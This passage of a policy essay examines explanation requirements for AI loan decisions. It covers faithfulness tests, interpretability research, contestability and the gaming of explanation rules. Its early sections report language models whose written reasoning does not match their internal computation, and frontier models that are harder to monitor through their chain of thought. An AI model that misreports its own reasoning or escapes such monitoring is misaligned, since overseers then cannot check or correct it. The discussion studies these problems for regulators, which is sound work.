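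The text can also describe a method that the model didn't use. Barez and colleagues cite a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Internally, the model combined a rough estimate with memorised sums, but when asked, it produced an explanation that described adding the digits and carrying the one. The Dutch data protection authority's example of the square root of 9 illustrates the same problem, and in the Claude study researchers had looked inside the model to check.

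### What a rule requiring readable reasoning would assume

The newest models depend less on written reasoning. According to Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" and could do many more tasks without any chain of thought. Monitorability means how well someone can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

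Davies and Bearman note that Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models, so the trend isn't uniform. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. It found that better base models and some architectural changes make models better at reasoning without written steps.

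A model's written reasoning is probably less reliable for a credit decision than for a difficult proof. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, and that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Refusing credit to someone who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000 is not a hard problem for a current model, so the model may not need the written reasoning to decide.

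Suppose a legislator required any AI system that decides on loans to write out its reasoning in readable language. Davies and Bearman list five conditions for monitoring a model through its chain of thought, and this rule would assume three of them: that the text exists and the model needs it, that people can read it, and that it matches the model's computation.

Developers have commercial reasons to break the first condition, because models that reason in internal numerical states, with no text at all, could be faster and more capable. Researchers have built such models, but nobody has confirmed that a leading model works this way. Press reports say GPT-6 Astra uses a "looped transformer", which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more reasoning before it writes anything, but OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. The second condition is already becoming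 harder to meet. OpenAI recently had to publish "plain-language interpretations" beside its agents' reasoning in an incident report. The rule would also assume that the bank can obtain the text, but a bank that rents a model might see only a summary, because developers have reasons to withhold text that competitors could use to train their own models.

The rule would therefore restrict which model architectures could be used. A legislator might want that for safety, to keep AI systems open to monitoring. But it would be a poor way to get loan decisions explained, because it would exclude a model that reasons without writing out its steps, even if someone found a good way to explain it, and allow a model that writes plausible but wrong reasons for its decisions.

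Davies and Bearman propose a less rigid rule, which would have developers report on each of the five conditions but let them choose the tests, so that they can use better ones as they appear. For example, between July and November 2026, Davies and Bearman replaced their own measure of readability, the share of the text that counted as human language, with a score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person can follow it. According to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026), reports on monitorability are already filed with the AI Office under an EU code of practice.

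### How quickly expert opinion on methods changes

If the text a language model writes is unreliable, a bank could try to explain the model by examining its internal workings. Researchers' views on how to do this have largely reversed within three years.

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons, which respond more or less strongly to an input. Early researchers found neurons that responded to unrelated things, most famously one that reacted to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". The median neuron in its small test model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability.

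Anthropic's alternative was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the first network's activity as a short list of "features", each ideally standing for one concept. The company announced that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". Sparse autoencoders soon dominated the field, and the research company Goodfire used them to build a public tool for exploring Meta's Llama 3.

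Doubts about sparse autoencoders soon followed. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that putting one into a language model usually reduced the model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations applies here too. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that ordinary neurons gave descriptions as compact as those from sparse autoencoders. Goodfire had retired its tool by February, according to a note on its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

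In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the original evidence against interpreting individual neurons, including a finding Cammarata had helped to publish. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative responses separately and estimates that roughly 90% of these responses have one main function in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, while 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most lenient measure.

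The change comes partly from better models and tools, and partly from asking what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it respond. Shone and Dunlap took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic in November 2026. One neuron in a Llama model adds the word "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks incoherent if you study only its inputs, but its contribution is the same each time. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

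This view may not last either. Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis, and the first challenge based on measurements came within weeks. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need more neurons for each word, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many as the smallest, so there is more to explain even if each neuron is clear. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) adds that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the results apply to those companies' unpublished designs. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models and towards more immediate safety work.

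Suppose the EU had named sparse autoencoders in the AI Act in 2024, when they were the most promising technique for language models. When the duties on providers of credit systems take effect in December 2027, banks and vendors would have to start using a technique that many of its early supporters had already moved on from. They could not use its successor until the EU amended the Act.

Methods for simple models stay usable much longer. The Federal Reserve Board's two comparisons still work for an additive scorecard after 44 years, and SHAP has been in use since 2017. A lawmaker can fairly safely name a technique if the rule explicitly applies only to a design that is already mature.

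### Duties that no technique can meet

Outcome rules still apply when model designs change because their wording doesn't depend on a technique. A rule can require a lender to give accurate reasons for refusing a loan whether the lender uses a scorecard or an AI agent. But nobody has shown that lenders can reliably identify the main reasons for an agent's refusal, so a lender that uses one may be unable to comply.

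Such a duty becomes a ban if authorities enforce it. The CFPB's 2022 circular on complex algorithms and the Dutch draft guidelines on opaque models both suggest this. Neither text explicitly prohibits language models, but a bank that took either one seriously would probably not let an agent refuse loans by itself.

If authorities don't enforce the duty, it has no practical effect. Banks send fluent letters that nobody has checked, and applicants can't tell whether a plausible reason is true. The car lenders that the CFPB examined came close to this with much simpler models. A language model makes it easier because it can write a specific, well-phrased reason for any decision. Evite and colleagues report that financial firms are already experimenting with language models that turn SHAP values into prose for their staff. They warn that the prose may not accurately reflect the underlying model.

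A ban that arises this way has some advantages over one that a legislator writes. It covers only the use that the bank can't explain, so the bank could still let the agent collect the evidence and leave the decision to a scorecard, much as in Leonelli's proposal. The ban would also end without an amendment as soon as someone found a technique that worked. If Cammarata is right, that could happen sooner than most people expected in 2023, though knowing what single neurons do is still far from explaining why thousands of them together produced a refusal.

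The drawback is that nobody announces such a ban. A cautious bank keeps its scorecard while a bolder competitor uses an agent, and neither knows which of them read the law correctly until a court decides. Courts and authorities could also accept approximate reasons. The duty would then still have force without acting as a ban, but someone would have to decide how approximate the reasons may be.

Process rules adapt more easily, mostly because they demand less. A bank can write a plan for explaining an agent just as it did for a scorecard. Unless the rule also sets a minimum, the plan can record that the bank found no adequate explanation and used the agent anyway. Even process rules can fail to keep up, as when the American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk.

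### Which phrases still fit an agent

The texts differ in how well their wording fits an AI agent that refuses a loan, or one that a French public body uses to refuse a benefit.

| Phrase or requirement | Where it comes from | Does it still make sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Points below a group's average | US commentary, two named methods | No, because the agent awards no points |
| Parameters and their weights | French decree | Hardly, because no weight in the model belongs to a factor |
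| "Factors actually considered or scored" | US commentary | "Scored" doesn't, while "considered" could cover everything the agent opened |
| Principal reasons | US credit law | Yes, but the lender needs a way to tell which evidence mattered |
| "Procedure and principles actually applied" | CJEU on the GDPR | "Procedure" does, "principles" only if the agent applies stable criteria |
| The logic of the automated processing | Consumer Credit Directive | Partly, because the agent may follow a different route for each applicant |
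| The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | AI Act, Article 86 | The role does, and the main elements raise the same difficulty as principal reasons |
| The data, their sources and the operations carried out | French decree | Yes, and a good log supplies all three |

"Principles" is the most doubtful of the phrases that partly survive. A bank that gives its agent a written lending policy could quote the policy to an applicant, but it would need evidence that the agent followed the policy in that applicant's case. The Court requires the principles "actually applied", and the experiments with hints show that a model can be influenced by something its account leaves out.

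The items in the French list that remain the most applicable when model designs change are those that cover what the system used and did, rather than how much each thing counted. They are more useful for an agent than for a scorecard, because a loan applicant already knows what she wrote on her form but doesn't know what an agent looked up. If the log shows that the agent checked a different company with a similar name to her employer's, she can object at once, though she still wouldn't know whether the mistake was why she was refused the loan.

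## Can the required outcome be measured?

An authority can enforce an outcome rule only if it can tell when an explanation falls short. In the loan example, the explanation had to reflect how the model reached the score and enable the applicant to contest the refusal. A supervisor with access to the model can test whether the explanation is faithful to it, although the available tests often give conflicting results. The supervisor also needs evidence about people to find out whether the applicant understands the letter or can use it to contest the refusal.

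### Testing faithfulness by changing the file

Most faithfulness tests change the inputs cited in an explanation and compare the model's output before and after. If a letter lists a missed payment as a reason, the tester deletes the missed payment from the file, or replaces it with a typical value, and runs the model again. If the score barely changes, the letter is probably wrong. Even a crude version of this test would show that the explanation in Rudin's example is wrong, because it cites the defendant's race, which is not an input to the original model.

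The test is less decisive when several inputs matter. Suppose a bank's model starts every applicant at 235 points and approves anyone who scores at least 200. It subtracts 25 points for a missed payment and 40 points if an applicant has both a new account and rising card balances. An applicant with all three problems scores 170. The bank wants to name one main reason and is choosing between the new account and the missed payment.

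| Test | Letter names the new account | Letter names the missed payment | Better letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the named factor. The score should rise a lot. | Rises by 40, to 210 | Rises by 25, to 195 | New account |
| Keep only the named factor. The score should stay near 170. | 235, which is 65 points away | 210, which is 40 points away | Missed payment |

Researchers call the deletion test comprehensiveness and the test that keeps only the cited factors sufficiency. Both tests are reasonable. The refusal depended on the new account, because the applicant would have got the loan without it. But a new account doesn't count against an applicant by itself, whereas a missed payment always does.

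If the explanation contains numbers, the tester can also check how well they predict changes in the score. This test, called infidelity, changes various combinations of inputs and calculates

infidelity = average of (predicted change − actual change)²

A lower result is better. If nobody in the background set has any of the three problems, SHAP gives this applicant −20 for the new account, −20 for the rising balances and −25 for the missed payment. An alternative explanation could give −40, −40 and −25, which is how many points each factor takes off her score when the other two stay in place. If the tester removes one factor at a time, the alternative predicts every change correctly and gets a result of 0, while SHAP gets about 267. If the tester tries all seven combinations equally often, SHAP gets about 229 and the alternative about 457, because the alternative counts the 40-point penalty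 twice whenever the new account and the rising balances are both removed. The tester's choice of combinations therefore determines which explanation is more faithful.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) rewrites eight published tests in a common form to find out why they conflict. Each test specifies which changes to make to the file, which response by the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to add up the results. The paper proves that any two of comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

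Such conflicts had made earlier researchers doubt the tests. One paper that Shanklin and colleagues quote found some tests "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Shanklin and colleagues think the tests disagree because they check different claims. A bare reason such as "new account" could mean that the refusal depended on the account being new, or that a new account was enough to cause it. More precise measurement won't reconcile the tests, so someone has to decide which claim the letter makes.

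The law can sometimes settle which approved applicant a refused applicant should be compared with. Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo designed for adverse action notices. It groups related inputs into factors, uses Shapley values to divide the gap between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among them, and reports the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the pass mark, because a notice explains why the lender refused rather than approved, and because one of the two comparisons in the official commentary uses applicants at or just above that mark. The procedure allows such a reference, but the Wells Fargo researchers illustrated it with a stronger profile, set at a favourable 75th percentile on every input.

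US law gives less guidance on joint effects. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 to an applicant's risk score but add nothing separately, while late payments add 3 and credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and enquiries. If the lender had wrongly recorded her card use as high, correcting it would lower her score by 4, more than removing either listed reason would, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

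A lender can rank factors by deleting each one separately and seeing what changes, but this is only a partial remedy. Suppose a penalty applies if an applicant has either of two problems, and she has both. Deleting either one leaves the penalty in place, so neither appears to have mattered.

For *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), FinRegLab worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University to test explanation tools from seven companies, along with open-source ones, on models that predict whether borrowers will default. The study examined whether a tool found the inputs that drove a refusal, whether different tools gave consistent reasons, and whether those reasons would be useful to an applicant. Some tools reliably found the right inputs, but quality varied, and no tool was best for every regulatory purpose. An outside body can therefore compare explanation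 tools without prescribing one. But Shanklin and colleagues point out that the study judged reasons by different criteria from theirs, so a tool that did well in it could do worse under another definition of faithfulness.

### Testing whether people understand

A person who receives a faithful letter may still not understand it. Researchers usually measure understanding by showing people explanations and then asking them to predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and Anchors, on text and on data in tables. The explanations clearly improved people's predictions in very few cases. LIME helped people predict the output for data in tables, and a method that showed similar past cases helped them predict how a change to the input would affect the output.

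People's ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them. A bank that asks customers whether its letters are clear would therefore learn little about whether those customers understand the model.

People who can predict a model's output may still fail to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. People who could see how a simple model worked predicted its output better. But people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because the extra detail overloaded them. Outcome rules that require understanding so that people can contest decisions may therefore not achieve this, because people need to notice what is wrong with a decision to contest it.

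Lawyers have had trouble with these explanations too. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* describes research that showed legal users texts in which LIME, SHAP or a similar tool had marked the passages that most influenced a model's classification. The users were unsure what to make of the markings. In a separate study, tax lawyers found the explanations completely unlike the material they normally work with. These experiments tested the tools' raw output, which is much harder to follow than a letter that says "your debts were too high for your income". They are better evidence against sending applicants SHAP charts than against using SHAP to choose the reasons for a letter.

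None of these participants had just been refused a loan. An applicant with money at stake might read more carefully, or be too upset to read carefully, so a regulator should test letters on people like those who will receive them.

### Evidence of an error nearby

Contestability is harder to test because it depends on what counts as a good objection. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) concludes that counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors can't supply evidence that should make a bank, by its own standards, reverse a decision. At best, these techniques show that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case.

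A lightly adapted version of one of their numerical examples shows why. A bank lends to people who have more than a 50% chance of repaying. Each applicant has an index between 0 and 1 that equals her true chance of repaying. The bank's model wrongly estimates that chance as twice the index for everyone below 0.5. An applicant with an index of 0.20 has a 20% chance of repaying, but the model estimates 40%, and the bank refuses her.

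She then receives a counterfactual explanation saying that the bank would have approved her at 0.26, where the model estimates 52%. She objects that someone almost identical to her would have got the loan. The bank was right to refuse her. The error she has found is that it would lend to the other person, whose true chance is only 26%.

LIME provides even weaker evidence. In the same example, the model's estimate starts to fall once the index passes 0.5, so an applicant at 0.6 gets an estimate of 80% when her true chance is 60%. LIME would show that a higher index counts against her, which makes no sense. But the bank rightly approves her and every similar applicant, so the explanation reveals a bad estimate but no wrong decisions.

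Freiesleben and colleagues assume in these examples that the applicant's intuitions about lending are right. If she is wrong, for example about whether a higher income always helps, a conflict between her intuition and the explanation doesn't show even a nearby error.

The paper then describes three kinds of evidence that could justify a reversal. The simplest is evidence that the bank used incorrect information and that the model approves the applicant once someone corrects the error. The applicant could also submit relevant facts that the model didn't use, much as a student accused of cheating might produce handwritten drafts. This evidence is harder to assess, because the bank's model can't calculate the effect of information it has no input for.

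The remaining kind of evidence comes from training more than one model. A bank usually makes some arbitrary choices when it builds a model, such as the random numbers that start the training. Suppose it repeats the process 100 times with different choices, and all 100 models perform about equally well. If 65 of them refuse the applicant and 35 approve her, then at least 35 must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. In general,

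chance that a model from this process is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the share that approve and the share that refuse

This gives a regulator a number for each applicant, which no other test of contestability does. But all 100 models could agree and still be wrong, for example if they learned from the same biased records. The calculation also assumes that her data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it chose. A 35% chance of error doesn't by itself show that this refusal was wrong, but it is a strong argument for having a person review it.

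Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to much of this evidence. Their argument is strongest for the recorded data, which Article 15 lets people see. It is weaker where a bank would have to train extra models for an applicant, because *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure the controller actually applied.

### Letting applicants question the model

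Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, propose a lower standard, under which a decision is contestable if the applicant has enough evidence to trigger a review, even if that evidence isn't strong enough to overturn the decision. By this standard, an odd result in a neighbouring case could be useful, because it may give the bank a good reason to review the decision. Under the Consumer Credit Directive, a consumer can request a review without any evidence, so the explanation matters mostly for her chances of getting the decision overturned.

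Counterfactuals often fail to meet even the lower bar, because many are true at once and only a few are useful. The paper discusses Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose rejection for low-skilled service jobs led to a lawsuit over the use of personality tests. A statement that he would have got an interview with a better personality test result would have helped his case. It could be equally true that he would have got one with a PhD, but knowing that would have been no use to him.

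The counterfactuals that help people challenge a rejection are also mostly different from those that help them improve their next application, because they often concern things people can't change, such as race or age. A bank that sends applicants only the smallest change needed for approval will therefore tend to leave out counterfactuals that suggest it discriminated.

Sending every relevant counterfactual would require many tests. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, even if changing only her sex or only her race would not change the decision. To rule this out, the bank has to test the characteristics in combination. Three characteristics make seven combinations and six make 63, even if each has only one alternative value.

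Counterfactuals are also an inefficient way to find clerical errors, because they reveal a wrong figure only if they happen to vary that input. Huang and Grote point out that it is easier to show applicants the record and ask whether it is correct.

Their main proposal is to let each applicant enter a limited number of altered files and see the model's decision on each. Behm could have tested a better personality score, then a different race, and dropped whichever suspicion turned out to be unfounded. A case worker with legal and statistical knowledge would help applicants choose what to test, since they may know their circumstances well without knowing which ones matter.

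The number of questions has to be limited, or people could use the answers to reconstruct the model or infer other people's data. Huang and Grote don't propose a specific limit, and they acknowledge that case workers cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues independently recommend the same kind of access, which they call "what-if" access. Both papers rely on conceptual or mathematical arguments, and neither tested the idea with applicants. It is still one of the more promising ideas here, because the applicant no longer depends on the bank to choose the right counterfactual. She still has to trust that the bank runs her questions through the model it really uses.

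A regulator could test whether explanations help people correct mistakes by altering the recorded income in a set of test files, having a bank generate its usual letters explaining its decisions, and counting how many readers notice the error and get it corrected. This would be a better measure than the share of complaints that succeed, which could be low either because the bank rarely makes mistakes or because its letters make them hard to spot.

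### Judging the justification instead

*Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* would have regulators look for a justification of the decision. It borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. Nobody expects a judge to describe which neurons fired while she was deciding a case, but if she relies on an expert witness, she must do more than report that the expert decided the matter. According to the paper, a bank that relies on a score should likewise do more than report it. The bank should set out the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them.

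Lawyers could grade such a letter much as they assess a court's reasons, so this outcome is easier to evaluate than it first appears. But a good grade wouldn't show that the model relied on the stated reasons.

A supervisor can check a bank's justification for refusing a loan without inspecting the model's internals. If the bank says it refused an applicant because her debts exceed a third of her income, the supervisor can count how many people with similar debts relative to income it accepted. If it lent to most of them, the justification leaves out whatever made the difference. This check tests faithfulness across the bank's decisions as a whole, so regulators who require justifications still have to measure faithfulness.

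### What one explanation reveals about the model

People who receive an explanation tend to draw further conclusions from it. An applicant who learns that the bank would have lent to her at £45,000 probably assumes that it would also have lent to her at £46,000. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) studies when an explanation supports any such conclusion.

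Their definition starts with all the models that the bank might be using, given what the applicant knows. She may know, for instance, that it uses a decision tree. Her score rules out every tree that would have scored her differently. The explanation is informative if it narrows down how the remaining trees could treat other people. More precisely, take a random sample S of possible applicants. The explanation is informative if

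Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0

F_predict is the set of models consistent with her score, and F_explain is the set of models also consistent with her explanation. The symbol ⊊ means that F_explain can produce some, but not all, of the patterns of results on S that F_predict can. The probability only has to be above zero, so an explanation passes even if it rules out very little.

Faithfulness tests don't measure how much an applicant learns from an explanation. A letter stating only that the model gave her 540 points is perfectly faithful, but she can't use it to rule out anything she couldn't already rule out from the score.

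The paper proves that SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. To explain the score of someone who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000, SHAP uses the model's average score and its scores for files that show an income of exactly £30,000 or a debt of exactly £12,000. If incomes and debts can take any value, a random sample of other applicants will almost certainly include nobody who matches either figure exactly. A deep enough tree can put each of those applicants in a small region of their own and give them any score, and its scores elsewhere can be set so that the SHAP values stay the same. The SHAP values are therefore compatible with any scores for the people in the sample.

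Limiting the tree's depth changes the result. A tree with at most three levels of questions can sort people into at most eight groups. If the sample includes people in all eight, the tree cannot contain any more hidden adjustments, so the SHAP values give some information about how it treats people outside the sample.

The same problem affects additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. SHAP reports exactly how much each curve contributed to the applicant's score. But if the curve for income can jump about without limit, you can't infer its height at £30,100 from its height at £30,000. The paper proves that the negative results still hold for any finite number of explanations.

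A counterfactual is more informative if it describes the smallest change that would have altered the decision. If the bank guarantees that no smaller change would have worked, the applicant knows that it would have refused anyone whose file differed from hers by less. Most software only searches for some nearby change and can't give this guarantee. Without it, a counterfactual is uninformative for complex models, because it shows the result for just one file.

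A guarantee about the model's stability would also help. Suppose the bank states that the applicant's file would have scored 585 with an income of £45,000, and guarantees that a £1,000 change in income never changes a score by more than 2 points. The pass mark is 580, so the applicant can work out that £42,500 would have been enough, with everything else the same. A regulator could require banks to include this kind of guarantee with a counterfactual, and it would be easy to provide for a simple model.

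The theorems are less damaging to explanation requirements than the word "uninformative" suggests. Günther and colleagues say that local explanations aren't wrong and can be a helpful guide where occasional mistakes don't matter much. The theorems concern conclusions that are certain, and the researchers leave probable conclusions to future work. The theorems also assume that exact matches almost never happen, whereas real incomes cluster at round figures. Above all, a refused applicant mainly wants to know about her own case. Even if a counterfactual is true of only one file, she still learns that the bank would have accepted that file, and a wrong debt figure in the letter is still wrong however the model treats everyone else.

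The results matter more for supervisors. A supervisor who reads a thousand SHAP explanations and concludes that the model treats people sensibly is relying on an assumption about how smoothly the model behaves. The supervisor would do better to test that assumption on the model itself.

### Are some legal demands impossible?

Rao (2025) goes further in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, arguing that some regulations may demand something mathematically impossible. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that reproduces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. An explanation is another program that imitates the model and is short enough for people to understand. If the explanation is much shorter than the model's shortest program, its output must differ from the model's for at least one input.

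Rao uses this to derive a "regulatory impossibility" theorem, which states that no legal framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may be contradictory, because it requires that users can interpret the output of systems that must also be accurate.

The first step is sound and is a more formal version of Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would be the model itself. The legal conclusion doesn't follow from it, for several reasons.

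An explanation that differs from the model for one input in a billion would satisfy the theorem's premise and still be accurate for every applicant the bank will ever have. The theorem is relevant only if the error is large enough to matter, but its lower bound on the error is the smallest possible gap between the model's output and any different output. For a yes-or-no decision, that gap is substantial, but it may occur for only one input. For a score that can take any value, different outputs can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero.

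Article 13 doesn't require a short program that imitates the whole system, either. Article 86 and US credit law concern individual decisions, and Rao argues that an explanation of how a model treats cases close to a given one can be far simpler than an explanation of the whole model.

Even that encouraging result is weaker than it seems. Where the region is small enough, the proof uses the model's own score as the explanation. If £1,000 of income changes a score by at most 2 points, then everyone within £2,500 of an applicant who scored 540, and otherwise identical to her, scores between 535 and 545. "About 540" is then an accurate imitation, but it is also the explanation that Günther and colleagues give as an example of a useless one. For larger regions, the proof divides the region into small pieces and gives each a constant score, but it doesn't account for the storage all those scores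 require.

Rao is right that no one could obey a law that required a complete, simple and error-free account of every model. None of the EU or US texts on credit requires that much. The paper's practical advice is better than its headline theorem. Rao recommends that regulators state how much error they will accept and set different limits for different purposes and levels of risk.

### What a regulator could test now

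None of the legal texts discussed so far sets a pass mark for explanations. The thresholds below are suggestions for a credit model that works from a table of inputs. Some follow from what the letter says, and others are judgements about how much error to tolerate.

| Check | Suggested threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses every input that the letter names | Every letter | Whether those inputs mattered most |
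| The letter shows the recorded value of each input it names | Every letter | Mistakes in inputs it doesn't name |
| The model approves the applicant when the bank enters the stated counterfactual | Every letter | Whether similar files would succeed |
| The named factors do nearly as well as the best possible selection | 90% of the possible improvement, in 95% of letters | Factors that would have been enough on their own |
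| Equally good models agree about the applicant | Human review if more than 10% disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Readers find planted errors | Clearly more often than readers who see only the decision | Whether the bank corrects real errors |

The first three checks can be strict because they compare a statement with a fact. For example, a letter that names an input the model doesn't have is false, however faithfulness is defined.

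It is fairer to compare the factors named in the letter with the best list of the same length than to require that correcting them reverse the refusal. Suppose an applicant falls 5 points short on each of 30 factors. She is 150 points below the pass mark, and no honest list of four factors could bring her up to it. To make the comparison, the tester replaces the named factors with the values of a reference applicant near the pass mark, measures the improvement, and then does the same for every other possible list of that length.

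With 30 factors, there are 27,405 possible lists of four, and a computer doing 1,000 runs a second could test them all in under half a minute. With a thousand separate variables, there are about 41 billion lists, and the same computer would need more than a year, so the bank would have to group its variables first. In the example from Shanklin and colleagues, the notice that lists late payments and enquiries achieves an improvement of 5.5, while late payments and high card use would achieve 7. The notice therefore reaches only 79% of the possible improvement and would fail.

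Under this check, a reason is something the refusal depended on, but other definitions are possible. This definition suits a law meant to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances. A regulator more concerned with exposing a lender's general policy might prefer to test which factors are enough to cause a refusal.

A supervisor can check a sample of letters instead of every one. If it picks 59 at random and none fails, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the bank's letters would fail, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. To lower that limit to 1%, it needs 299 letters without a failure. Random selection is essential because a bank that chooses the sample can pick its best letters.

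The 10% limit for disagreement between models is the most arbitrary number in the table. A lower limit catches more doubtful refusals but sends more files to loan officers, so a regulator should measure how many applicants each limit would affect before choosing one. The last check has no absolute pass mark because nobody knows what share of planted errors a good letter should help people find. A comparison with people who received no explanation would at least show whether the letter helps.

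An AI agent's decision can vary between runs, so the counterfactual check would have to be looser. The bank could run the altered file 20 times and tell the applicant how often the agent approved it.

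## How can each kind of rule be gamed, and what limits it?

A supervisor that publishes a pass mark for explanations tells banks what to prepare for, and a bank may look for the easiest way to appear compliant. Applicants may be tempted to use an explanation to get a loan they can't repay. The remedies for these two problems conflict, because catching a misleading bank takes more disclosure, at least to an inspector, while banks cite gaming by applicants as a reason to disclose less.

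### What a bank can still choose under a method rule

If a law requires SHAP, a bank still chooses the background set, the algorithm that approximates the values, and how to group inputs. A bank that wants to keep a factor out of its letters may find a defensible combination of these that ranks the factor lower. For American scorecards, the Federal Reserve Board narrowed the choice of background set to two groups.

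The way a bank records an input can also affect the explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, found that sorting a continuous input into bands, such as recording an age of 34 as "30 to 39", can substantially change its SHAP importance while the model stays the same. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), which compares SHAP with LIME on a model that predicts income, cautions that banding also changes the value the model receives, so part of the difference may come from the new input. It adds that explanation tools can give different results from run to run, so a shift smaller than that variation doesn't show that banding had an effect.

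A law that only required "a recognised feature attribution method" would leave far more room for gaming. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022), 21 of 25 data scientists who used these tools at American technology and finance companies said they had often seen different methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One data scientist recalled a loan refusal in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards the refusal and another counted it in the applicant's favour.

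The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, which makes 15 pairs. They used a neural network with only seven inputs, trained on data about 4,937 defendants. For some defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs showed a negative rank correlation, meaning that inputs near the top of one method's list tended to be near the bottom of the other's. The methods generally disagreed more on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. On news text, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the leading words. However, LIME and SHAP largely agreed about which parts of a photograph mattered.

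Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. If professionals with nothing at stake choose this way, a bank can pick the explanation it prefers and truthfully say that it followed common practice.

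A rule requiring two explanation methods to agree might not close this gap. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something a developer can control while training the model. Agreement could then reflect how the bank built its model, so it would be weak evidence that either explanation is true.

A rule that requires counterfactuals leaves the lender a different choice, which is which counterfactual to give, because many are usually true at once. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical lender who refuses a woman a loan. He truthfully tells her that he would have accepted her with €10,000 more income and two more years of work, but he would also have accepted her if she had been a man. He had said that he preferred explanations with the fewest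 changes, and by that criterion he should have given her the second one. A lender that hasn't committed to a criterion can look at all the possible explanations first, then announce a criterion that favours the one it wants to give.

In one of the paper's tests, the explainer's stated criterion was to minimise the number of changes, but it also avoided changing sex, relationship or marital status, which was not disclosed. An auditor who checked ten cases would have found nothing wrong. Checking 100 would have exposed eight cases in which a better explanation existed by the stated criterion. When the software searched for counterfactuals partly at random, the variation between runs often hid the selection completely. Hinns and colleagues therefore want firms to declare their settings and random seeds (the numbers that start the software's random choices) in advance, and sectors such as banking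 to agree on shared specifications. They concede that rerunning the declared procedure can't show whether the firm tried others first.

Researchers have shown that a firm can also manipulate the results of explanation tools, including SHAP and LIME, so that a biased model looks harmless.

### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

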